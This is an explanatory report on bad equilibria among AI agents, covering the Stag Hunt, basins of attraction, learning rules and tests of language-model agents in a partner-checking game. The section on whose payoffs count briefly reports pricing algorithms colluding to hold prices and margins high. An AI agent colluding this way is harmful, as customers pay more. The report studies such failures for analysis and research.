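# Bad equilibria among AI agents: predicting, detecting and leaving them

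## What counts as a bad equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It was developed to study people and firms, but it applies just as well to groups of AI agents, which are programs that set prices, trade, or pass work to one another with little human supervision. These groups tend to settle into stable patterns of behaviour, and sometimes the pattern is a bad one. In a bad pattern, no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, even though every agent would do better under another pattern that is just as stable. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of how populations of AI agents change their conventions, lists several AI systems with many possible stable patterns. Pricing programs can settle at any of many price levels, automated traders can converge on common signals, and agents that exchange messages can converge on any of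 many protocols.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose everyone on an island drives on the right. A driver who switches to the left will crash, so "all right" is a Nash equilibrium, and "all left" is one for the same reason. Now suppose the island's bends and junctions suit left-hand driving, so that everyone would travel a little faster and more safely if everyone kept left. "All right" is then *Pareto-inferior*, which means that another available outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. A *bad equilibrium* is one that is Pareto-inferior to another equilibrium. The better outcome must also be an equilibrium so that the group would stay there after switching.

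Fully competitive games cannot have bad equilibria. The agents' rewards in such a game add up to a constant, so one agent's gain is always another's loss and no outcome is Pareto-inferior to any other. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents at once by reward), makes this point and adds that in other games an equilibrium can be suboptimal for every agent.

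Keeping right is also a *convention*, a regular way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in 1969, and his account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). His conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, require that everyone conform, that everyone expect the others to conform, and that some alternative would have worked if people had followed it instead. They don't require the alternatives to be equally good.

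*Lock-in* is the persistence of a convention, even when a better one exists, because any agent that abandons it alone ends up worse off. The island example comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He observed that the winning side of the road need not be the better one, that something as trivial as a dog running into the road might decide which side wins, and that small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail to reverse the result.

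In Arthur's formal model, buyers choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology is worth more to a buyer the more people have already adopted it. At first, buyers choose the technology they naturally prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Eventually one technology gets far enough ahead that even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it, and from then on everyone does. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), describes the resulting path as "not necessarily efficient" and "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies".

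Arthur's buyers look only at past adoptions. They don't need to guess what anyone else will do, so the model is not a game in the strategic sense. He noted that the value of a standard or convention also depends on later choices, so an expectation about which one will prevail can fulfil itself even if it has little basis. Groups of AI agents are usually in the same position as people choosing a standard. Economists have argued ever since about how often real markets lock in to the worse option. The question is hard to settle partly because the losing technology never got the use that would have improved it, so nobody can observe how good it would have become.

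### The Stag Hunt

The standard model of a bad equilibrium is the *Stag Hunt*, named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters must work together to catch a deer, but each can catch a hare alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for building AI that helps people and machines cooperate, gives a two-agent version. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row and the second is its partner's.

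| | Partner: Stag | Partner: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are both Nash equilibria because neither agent gains by switching alone. An agent that switches to Hare from Stag–Stag drops from 1 to 0, and an agent that switches to Stag from Hare–Hare drops from 0 to −1.2. The mixed outcomes are not Nash equilibria because at least one agent gains by switching. Hare–Hare is a bad equilibrium because it is Pareto-inferior to Stag–Stag.

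An agent's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its partner playing Stag. Playing Stag has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, while Hare yields 0 whatever the partner does. Stag is better only if *p* exceeds 1.2/2.2, about 0.55.

All-Stag is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. All-Hare is the *risk-dominant* one because the threshold is above one half. Against a partner that is equally likely to do either, Stag would earn −0.1 on average and Hare earns 0. The margin is small, and if the lone stag hunter lost exactly 1, the threshold would be one half and neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant. Other versions of the game require much more confidence in the partner. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) uses one in which a hare is always worth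 3, a shared stag 4 and a failed stag hunt 0, so an agent needs to be more than 75% confident that its partner will hunt stag.

The risky action is harder to sustain in larger groups. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game for any number of players, with a safe action whose payoff is fixed and a risky action whose payoff rises as more players take it. In the harshest case, the hunt fails unless everyone joins. With the payoffs in the table and ten agents deciding independently, each agent needs the chance that all nine others join to exceed 0.55, so each of those nine must play Stag with a probability of at least about 0.935. With a hundred agents, that probability must be above 0.99. Agents that trust one another enough to play Stag in pairs can therefore be right to play safe in a larger group.

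Whether all-Hare is a convention depends on the definition. Lewis requires each participant to want the others to conform. The philosopher Seumas Miller pointed out that all-Hare fails this test, because a hare hunter does not care what its partner hunts (his objection is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dafoe and colleagues use the word more loosely, for self-enforcing patterns in beliefs, and all-Hare fits that sense well enough, since each agent hunts hare because it expects the other to.

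Their agenda also includes an early warning about AI in particular. Much cooperation depends on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that history has already fixed, so as AI systems spread through society, "we do not want to unintentionally lock in sub-optimal equilibria". They want deployed systems to be "forward compatible with future advances in cooperation". This most naturally means that an agent released today should be able to adopt a better way of cooperating when one appears, even if most of its current partners still use the old one.

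The warning rests on an argument that moving to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than sustaining one. Agents that already cooperate get new evidence every round that cooperation benefits them and that their partners keep to it. Agents outside the cooperative equilibrium have no such record, and Dafoe and colleagues write that they must "jointly imagine or stumble towards this new equilibrium". In a Stag Hunt pair that has always hunted hare, each agent has seen its partner play Stag with frequency 0, far below the 0.55 threshold. Reading the payoff table does not help much, since both agents may know that all-Stag yields 1 and still doubt each other. An agent that tries Stag alone gets −1.2, which is one reason trial-and-error learning tends to favour the safe outcome.

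This argument is based on the structure of the game, and it doesn't rule out ways to leave a bad equilibrium. An agent that can work through the possible strategies may find a cooperative equilibrium it has never experienced, though Dafoe and colleagues add that an agent with an imperfect model can also switch to the wrong strategy. Agents may also be able to tell each other what they intend to do.

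### Failures that resemble it

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the failure most often confused with a bad equilibrium. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each, as in the Stag Hunt. But an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator gets −0.5. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The outcome is bad for the group, but there is no better equilibrium to move to. In a Stag Hunt, an operator may only need to change what the agents expect of each other, and the new outcome then holds by itself. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can still gain 0.5 by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so someone has to change the payoffs or the rules.

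Repetition is one such change. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 60% chance of another, and players choose between two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then always defect. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators can expect 5 each and two constant defectors 2.5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector can expect 4.5 and the conditional cooperator 1.5. The repeated game is a Stag Hunt, because the best response to a conditional cooperator is now to cooperate conditionally too, for 5 instead of 4.5. Conditional cooperation is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Agents that meet repeatedly may thus face a bad equilibrium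 where a single meeting would have been a dilemma. The exact payoffs can matter as much as repetition. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a team of agents that can face either a dilemma or a bad equilibrium, depending on its rewards.

Not everyone keeps the two apart. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses "lock-in" for a state in which people each have sensible reasons to hand work to AI but together weaken shared standards of knowledge. It models this state as a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the term here means only that a poor outcome persists.

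A group can also fail without reaching any equilibrium, because its members follow incompatible strategies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated driving. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to follow different rules for emergency vehicles. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A second model with vision described each road scene to both copies, and each then chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the result doesn't estimate how often deployed agents would fail this way, but it shows that two conventions can fail together even if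 each works when everyone follows it. The outcome was not an equilibrium, because either driver would have done better by switching to the other's rule.

In a bargaining problem, several equilibria are efficient and the agents disagree about which is best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents must pick the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 and 2, and they get nothing if their choices differ. The first option has the higher total, but the second gives the worse-off agent more. If two companies train their agents separately, one to maximise the total and the other to protect whoever has least, the agents may insist on different options and both get nothing. Neither agreement is a bad equilibrium in the Pareto sense, because switching to the other would leave one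 agent worse off. Unlike applying the Pareto test, choosing between the two agreements requires a theory of fairness.

The boundary isn't perfectly clear, though, because a bargaining game can also have a bad equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar game in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one who gets their way receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but there is a third in which both choose at random, each favouring their own preferred restaurant. Each then receives only two-thirds on average, which is less than they would get by meeting at either restaurant.

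Whether an equilibrium is bad depends on whose payoffs count. Collusion can be good for the agents involved and bad for other people. Hammond and colleagues use the term for cooperation between AI systems that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. Two pricing programs that hold prices high may have found the best equilibrium available to them, but their customers pay more. Their survey cites investigations of German petrol stations, where the adoption of price-setting algorithms raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in duopolies. A regulator would not want to move such sellers to an equilibrium that is even more profitable for them.

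Collusion is one of three failure modes in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy. The other two are miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective fail to achieve it, and conflict, which covers any Pareto-inferior outcome among agents whose interests partly overlap. Bad equilibria have no category of their own and can fall under either of these two. If the island's drivers all share one goal but settle on the worse side of the road, that is miscoordination. All-Hare in the Stag Hunt is strictly a conflict, because the survey's definition of miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes and the hunters' preferences are only symmetric. An agent that hunts stag alone gets the worst result in the game, while its partner does no worse than under all-Hare. However, the survey allows that miscoordination can also occur where interests overlap heavily without being identical.

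The label matters because the survey makes different forecasts for miscoordination and conflict. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are more pessimistic about conflict, which greater capability may make worse because the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want. Neither forecast fits the Stag Hunt very well. Once everyone is hunting stag, no agent has an incentive to switch, so the reason for pessimism about conflict doesn't apply. But a more capable agent surrounded by hare hunters still does best by hunting hare, and its added capability may only make it surer of that.

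## Predicting which equilibrium learning agents will reach

All-Stag and all-Hare are both stable once a group is there, so the payoff table alone can't tell an operator which one to expect. A forecast also needs facts about the agents. It has four steps:

1. List the equilibria.
2. For each action, work out how confident an agent must be in its partners before that action is its best choice.
3. Find out how the agents behave at the start.
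4. Find out how they learn and how often they make errors.

The Stag Hunt table already covers most of the first two steps, including the threshold of 0.55 (more exactly 0.545) for playing Stag. The list of equilibria also needs a third, in which every agent plays Stag with exactly the threshold probability, so both actions earn the same on average and nobody gains by changing. Groups rarely stay at this equilibrium, because the slightest drift makes one action better than the other, but it marks the border between the other two.

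### Basins of attraction

Suppose the members of a large group meet in random pairs, and occasionally one of them switches to whichever action does better against the current mix. If 60% of the group hunts stag, Stag earns 0.12 on average and Hare earns 0. Agents that reconsider choose Stag, which makes Stag more attractive, and the group ends at all-Stag. If only 50% hunt stag, Stag earns −0.1, so agents switch to Hare and the group ends at all-Hare.

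The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning process converges to it. In this game, all-Hare's basin covers every starting share of stag hunters below 54.5%, and all-Stag's covers every share above that. An operator who knew nothing about the starting share and treated every value as equally likely would give all-Stag a 45% chance.

The theory in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, predicts poorly for agents that learn from what their partners actually do. It selects the equilibrium that fully rational players would choose by reasoning alone, regardless of the starting point. Because it gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, it picks all-Stag here. The argument is that rational players can all see that all-Stag is best for everyone, and can expect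 each other to act on it. That expectation is the weak point of the argument, and Harsanyi dropped the priority of payoff dominance in a later theory.

### Rare errors and the long run

Learning agents explore, misread messages and lose connections. If enough of them err at about the same time, the group crosses from one basin into the other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Peyton Young, 1993) model agents that nearly always choose the best response to what others have been doing, but occasionally choose at random. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the group spends almost all its time there in the long run when random choices are rare.

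Finding the stochastically stable equilibrium is mostly a matter of counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. If 100 agents all hunt hare and 54 switch to Stag by mistake, the share of stag hunters is still below the 54.5% needed to make Stag the better choice, so the next agents to reconsider will go back to Hare. With 55 mistakes, Stag becomes the better choice and the rest follow. In the other direction, all-Stag collapses once the number of stag hunters falls to 54, which takes 46 mistakes. All-Hare is stochastically stable because it takes more mistakes to leave than all-Stag. In any symmetric game with two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium takes more mistakes to leave if the group is large enough.

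*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a model in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action. If that agent picks the wrong action 1% of the time, a difference of nine errors makes visits to all-Stag about 10¹⁸ times rarer than visits to all-Hare in this model.

Stochastic stability describes the long run, which can take extremely long to arrive. If 100 agents start at all-Stag, the expected wait before they leave is around 10²⁰ individual decisions, or several million years at a million decisions a second, even with the error rate raised to 10%, which should shorten the wait. Leaving all-Hare takes hundreds of millions of times longer. In practice, a group this size will stay wherever its early history put it, so the basins of attraction give a better forecast than stochastic stability,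 which identifies the equilibrium that would eventually prevail.

In a small group, by contrast, an operator could see switches in both directions in an afternoon. With ten agents and the same 10% error rate, the group leaves all-Stag after about 1,800 decisions on average and all-Hare after about 15,000. It would spend roughly nine times as long at all-Hare as at all-Stag.

The wait also depends on who meets whom. Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) showed that it can be short even in a large group if agents deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the stag hunters stand in a ring and each plays against the agents on its left and right. If two adjacent agents choose Hare by mistake, the next agent along has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare. Its chance of meeting a stag hunter is 0.5, below the threshold, so it switches too, and Hare can spread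 around the whole ring. Two errors are now enough, compared with 46 when all the agents deal with each other. A group of agents that pass work along a fixed chain may therefore fall out of a good equilibrium much more easily than one whose members all deal with each other.

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If hare hunters try Stag by mistake 10% of the time, and stag hunters try Hare by mistake only 1% of the time, 55 mistaken choices of Stag are far more likely than 46 mistaken choices of Hare. All-Stag becomes the stochastically stable outcome, although the payoffs haven't changed.

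### How the learning rule changes the outcome

In *log-linear learning*, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, and it chooses actions with higher payoffs with higher probability. The more a mistake would lower its payoff, the less likely the agent is to make it. In the two-agent Stag Hunt, an agent loses 1 in payoff by switching away from Stag–Stag and 1.2 by switching away from Hare–Hare, so the pair leaves Stag–Stag more easily and the rule favours Hare.

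Other rules favour Stag. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) compared log-linear learning with a rule that Marden and colleagues had designed to find the outcome with the highest total payoff. Under that rule, discontent agents pick actions at random, while content agents repeat their last action apart from very rare experiments. When something changes, an agent is much more likely to become content if its payoff is high, so agents tend to keep searching until their payoffs are good.

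Zhang and colleagues tested each learning rule on a two-stage Stag Hunt, running it 100 times for 10,000 updates. Two agents who hunted stag in both stages received 3.75 each at the end, while two hare hunters shared a reward of 2. Log-linear learning settled on Hare, and the other rule settled on Stag.

The second rule does not suit every setting. It is designed to reach the highest total payoff whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma it can hold agents at mutual cooperation even though each would gain by defecting. That is fine if one operator controls every agent, but an agent built by somebody else has a reason to use a different rule. Zhang and colleagues also cover a variant that chooses only among equilibria. They prove what happens in the limit but leave open how long it takes, which is an important gap given the waiting times above.

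Agents' attitude to risk also affects which equilibrium they reach. Mohammadi and colleagues published theorems in September 2026 about agents that don't simply maximise their average payoff. Each agent scores an action by (1/*β*) log E[*e*^(*βR*)], where *R* is the uncertain payoff and E means the average over possible partners. For small *β*, this is approximately the average payoff plus *β*/2 times the variance. Agents with a positive *β* are risk-seeking and give extra weight to the best results, while those with a negative *β* are risk-averse and give extra weight to the worst.

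Their example is a Stag Hunt with these payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

| | Partner: Risky | Partner: Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 4 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 2 | 3 |

An agent that cares only about the average payoff needs to be 60% confident in its partner before it plays Risky. Under the formula, that threshold is 89% at *β* = −1 and 29% at *β* = 1. It falls to 50% at a *β* of about 0.28, and at that point the stochastically stable equilibrium in a large enough group switches from the safe one to the better one. A second theorem gives the same pattern for log-linear errors, though the switch may come at a different *β*. With the payoffs of the original Stag Hunt table and equally likely errors, the switch comes at about 0.17, so a slight taste for risk would be enough to make all-Stag the long-run outcome.

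If one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, every large group selects it in the long run, regardless of risk attitude. This doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt, because the lower-payoff equilibrium, Hare, has the better worst case.

The theorems concern the long run, and a simulation in the same paper supports them less than it appears to. Two groups of 100 agents, with half of each group starting on each action, made 1,500 decisions in total. The outcomes changed close to the risk levels at which the error counts tie, but with an error rate of about 1 in 22,000, most runs would have contained no errors. The simulation mainly shows that risk attitude moves the boundary between the basins. This is arguably more useful to an operator than the long-run result, because the shift takes effect immediately.

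### What earlier reinforcement learners did

In reinforcement learning experiments, agents also tended towards safe actions, even when their interests were identical. The classic case is the *climbing game* from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the resulting cell. Each average is an action's mean payoff against a partner that chooses at random.

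| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **B's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11 each, at a0 and b0. But early in training both agents are exploring, so each action earns roughly its average across the other agent's actions, and a2 and b2 look best by a wide margin. The agents therefore start with a2 and b2, which give them 5 each. This isn't an equilibrium, because b1 earns B 6 against a2, as B soon discovers. Once B plays b1, A does better with a1, which brings both to 7. They stay at this bad equilibrium because an agent that tries its part of the best outcome alone gets −30.

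In this failure, called *relative overgeneralization*, learners prefer an action because it does tolerably well against many partner actions, and miss one that does very well against the right partner action. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that saw only their own rewards with agents that also tracked what their partner did, and the second kind did little better. Those agents had learned that a0 and b0 together gave a reward of 11, but they still valued each action by its average reward against a partner that had mostly been choosing other actions.

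Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, point out that the problem needs at least three actions per agent when rewards are shared, which may be why researchers who used small test games were slow to study it. With two actions and a symmetric shared reward, a mismatch gives both actions the same reward, so the action that belongs to the better equilibrium also has the better average reward. The Stag Hunt has the problem with only two actions because its rewards are not shared, and the lone stag hunter bears the whole loss.

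Wei and Luke's remedy is *lenient learning*. An agent first judges each action by the best reward it has produced, ignoring bad results that may be due to a partner's exploration. It gradually shifts to average rewards as the partner's behavior settles. Without this shift, the agent would favor actions that had merely been lucky, since rewards are often partly random. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) describes a simpler related method, hysteretic learning, in which agents update faster after better-than-expected results than after worse ones. It reports that lenient learning has been more stable than hysteretic learning.

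*Policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's action probabilities step by step in whatever direction raises its expected reward, have the same weakness. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on how often such learners reach all-Stag. In their version of the game, two stag hunters get *a* each and two hare hunters get *d* each. When the choices differ, the hare hunter gets *b* and the stag hunter gets *c*. If the ratio *ε* = (*a* − *b*)/(*d* − *c*) is below 1 and both agents start with random probabilities of playing Stag, their chance of ending at all-Stag is at most (2*ε* + *ε*²)/(1 + 2*ε* + *ε*²).

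Stag is the better choice only if an agent is more than 1/(1 + *ε*) confident that the other will play it too. If both agents start with a probability of playing Stag below that threshold, each does better by playing Stag less, and they slide to all-Hare. The bound is the chance that they don't both start below the threshold. It overestimates the success rate, because many pairs with only one agent below the threshold also fail. With the payoffs in the original Stag Hunt table, the bound is 70%, but following the gradient exactly succeeds about 41% of the time.

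Tang and colleagues then trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, setting *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1 and making the lone stag hunter's payoff steadily worse. Their formula gives these limits:

| Payoff to a lone stag hunter (*c*) | Confidence needed to play Stag | Highest possible chance of all-Stag |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% |

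Across ten runs at each setting, the agents rarely reached all-Stag, and they reached it less often as the loss from a failed attempt grew. Only that loss changed between settings. The value of all-Stag stayed at 4, because no agent incurs the loss when the whole group hunts stag.

Their remedy, *reward randomization*, is to draw several sets of payoffs at random, train a new pair of agents on each, and score every pair in the original game. They keep the best pair and, if necessary, train it further on the original payoffs. Some of the altered games have a much larger basin for Stag, so some pairs learn to play it. These pairs keep playing Stag in the original game because all-Stag is an equilibrium there. Tang and colleagues prove that *N* such attempts find all-Stag with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, however harsh the original game is, so ten attempts are enough for 99%. Restarting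 ordinary training at *c* = −100 would take about 35 attempts for an even chance, on an optimistic estimate.

The method also worked in richer settings, including a two-player version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells and can eat each other. In the harsher of two variants, it reached an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for training many ordinary pairs in parallel and 3.2 for a strong exploration technique. The best starting candidate came from removing the bonus for eating the other player. In the milder variant, the gain was much smaller, 4.3 against 3.8. Tang and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, and the method required someone to know which parts of the reward were worth varying. Still, the larger gain is hard to attribute to chance, and it supports the diagnosis that the agents could cooperate but ordinary training almost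 never started them in the right basin.

### Where the forecast breaks down

The forecast is sensitive to payoffs that an operator may not know. If the lone stag hunter in the original table lost 0.8 instead of 1.2, the threshold would fall from 0.55 to 0.44, making all-Stag risk-dominant and reversing the long-run prediction. Payoffs are especially uncertain when the agents belong to different companies, which have little reason to reveal what their agents are trying to maximise.

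Knowing that agents are competent learners isn't enough to predict which equilibrium they will reach. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, consider agents that do nearly as well over time as if they had stuck to the best single action, a common standard for good learning. Yet two such agents can settle on the worse action in a game where both get 2 if they match on one action and 1 if they match on the other.

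Basins are also harder to map when agents have more than two actions, because the boundaries run through a space of possible mixtures instead of sitting at a single number. Agents may move towards the action that looks best at first and later leave it, as they did with a2 in the climbing game. General results are weaker too. For one game with four actions, Mohammadi and colleagues can guarantee the best-paying equilibrium when *β* is above 0.23 and the safest one when it is below −0.35. Agents that maximise their average payoff, at *β* = 0, fall in between, where the theorem guarantees neither. For a real system with hundreds of possible messages or prices, simulating the learning process from many starting points is probably more informative than looking for a formula.

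Agents may also arrive with their own conventions. Loftin and colleagues describe a population whose members begin every interaction by signalling what they want through a coded sequence of moves. If the partner gives a valid reply, both go on to an efficient equilibrium. Otherwise, the member treats the partner as an impostor and switches to a cautious strategy. A newcomer that knows the payoffs exactly could still fail, because the code is arbitrary and can't be worked out from the payoffs. Loftin and colleagues show that the newcomer can solve this by watching members of the population interact with each other. It only has to imitate them until it reaches a good pattern, and can then hold its partner there.

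Language-model agents are an extreme case of prior knowledge, since their training data includes text about games like the Stag Hunt. An operator cannot assume that they start from a random mix of actions and has to measure which actions they choose at first.

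## Testing whether language-model agents are stuck

A group can perform badly without being stuck in a bad equilibrium. Its agents may be incapable of doing better, or there may be no better pattern of behavior that would last. The test below helps to separate these cases. It combines methods from the studies in this section and is not an established procedure.

1. Change one agent's behaviour while the others carry on as before. If it earns more, the group was not at an equilibrium.
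2. Change every agent's behaviour together, then let them all choose freely again. If some earn more, none earn less, and they keep to the new pattern, the old equilibrium was a bad one.
3. Restart the group from several different initial states. If it ends up in different places, its history is part of what keeps it where it is.
4. Divide the payoff the agents reached by what they would get at the best equilibrium.

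An operator who controls every agent can run all of this on a copy of the system. If the agents belong to several companies, each company can vary its own agent, but the joint change needs every company to cooperate. The experiments below are all simulations in which the researchers controlled the whole group, so the results can't show how often deployed agents get stuck.

### Checking a partner's work

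*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* contains a game that suits the test well, because its equilibria follow directly from the payoffs. Each of two agents must pick an option in its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the partner can find out which, by paying 0.10 to check and giving up a side task worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. An agent gets 0.15 for picking the best safe option in its own case, and both get another 0.50 if both succeed. If checkers always post correct warnings, and agents without a warning always choose wrongly, the payoffs are:

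| | Partner checks | Partner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Doesn't check** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

When neither agent in a pair checks, each gets 0.35. An agent that starts checking alone gets −0.10, so the pair is at an equilibrium. If both check, each gets 0.55, and an agent that stops alone gets 0.50, so this is an equilibrium too. Not checking is therefore a bad equilibrium, with a payoff ratio of 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

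If an agent believes its partner will check with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 0.55*p* − 0.10(1 − *p*) from checking and 0.50*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) from not checking. These are equal at *p* = 0.9. Not checking is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin, and the learners in the previous section would very probably end up not checking.

Adding 1 to every payoff would raise the ratio from 0.64 to 0.87 without changing any agent's best choice, so the ratio means little unless zero is a natural starting point. It is safer to report the gap as well, which here is 0.20 per agent.

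Researchers can turn the bad equilibrium into a dilemma by raising the cost of checking. Mutual checking gives each agent 0.65 minus the cost, and an agent that stops while its partner continues gets 0.50, so mutual checking is no longer an equilibrium above a cost of 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still do better if both checked than if neither did, but each would gain by stopping, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the share of agents that checked in 45 two-agent games at each cost, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

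| Cost | Mutual checking is... | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | the better equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.10 | the better equilibrium | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.15 | only just an equilibrium | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | better, but not an equilibrium | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | no better than not checking | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.40 | worse than not checking | 4% | 13% | 0% |

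Sol and Opus were mostly not stuck. They checked when the cost was low, even though not checking was the safe choice and they had no history of successful cooperation, since each game was separate. This is a good reason to test forecasts about trial-and-error learners on language models before applying them there.

When checking cost 0.20, most agents still checked, although each would have gained by stopping. In a related experiment, the researcher scripted the partner and varied the agent's share of the team reward. Opus checked in 46% of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98%, even though both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. An operator should therefore measure what an agent would earn by changing its behaviour,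 rather than infer it from the agent's decision not to change.

Fable's low checking rate in the original game probably isn't clear evidence of a trap. Its teams never succeeded, even when checking was free. When it was free, 56% of agents checked, but only about 6% received a correct warning and acted on it. If most checks are wasted, mutual checking doesn't yield 0.65, and agents may be sensible to give up on it. Making both agents check would show whether they can reach the better payoff.

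Large groups of Opus agents are a better candidate for a bad equilibrium. With the cost at 0.10, the checking rate fell from 90% in pairs to 15% in groups of ten, and no group of six or more succeeded. Success now required every agent to choose correctly. In a group of ten, checking was worthwhile only if an agent was at least 90% confident that all nine others would check, which means about 98.8% confidence in each of them if they decide independently. An Opus agent that started checking alone would lose 0.45, but all ten would gain if they all checked and warned reliably. To show that they were stuck, an experimenter would still have to get all ten to change together and see whether they kept checking afterwards.

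In the same ten-agent game, Sol agents checked 96% of the time and averaged about 0.41 each under the game's scoring rule, compared with 0.31 for Opus agents. Their behavior wasn't quite an equilibrium, though. If each of the other nine agents checks 96% of the time, the chance that all nine check is 69%, so an agent could gain about 0.10 by no longer checking. The Sol agents' higher average depended on their being more willing to check than their payoffs justified.

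The list of equilibria may also be incomplete. In the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible score was always the unsafe one. With another model, Muse Spark 1.1, an automatic method for improving prompts added an instruction to avoid the top-scoring option. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% to almost zero. An agent that uses this shortcut and also completes its side task gets 1.00, so the 0.55 from mutual checking was not the best available payoff. But success with the shortcut dropped to 12.5% when the top score no longer identified the unsafe option, and to zero when the lowest-scoring option was always the unsafe one.

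### Evidence that many models find the better equilibrium

In a *weakest-link game*, each player chooses an effort level, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level chosen. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on this game and five others. In the standard set-up, ten agents chose efforts from 0 to 10, and each received twice the lowest effort, minus its own effort.

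Every equal level of effort is an equilibrium. If all ten agents choose 4, each gets 4, and an agent that moves alone to either 3 or 5 gets 3. The best equilibrium is everyone choosing 10, so the payoff ratio is the shared effort divided by 10. Human groups typically fall to an average effort of about 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds, which gives a ratio of at most 0.4.

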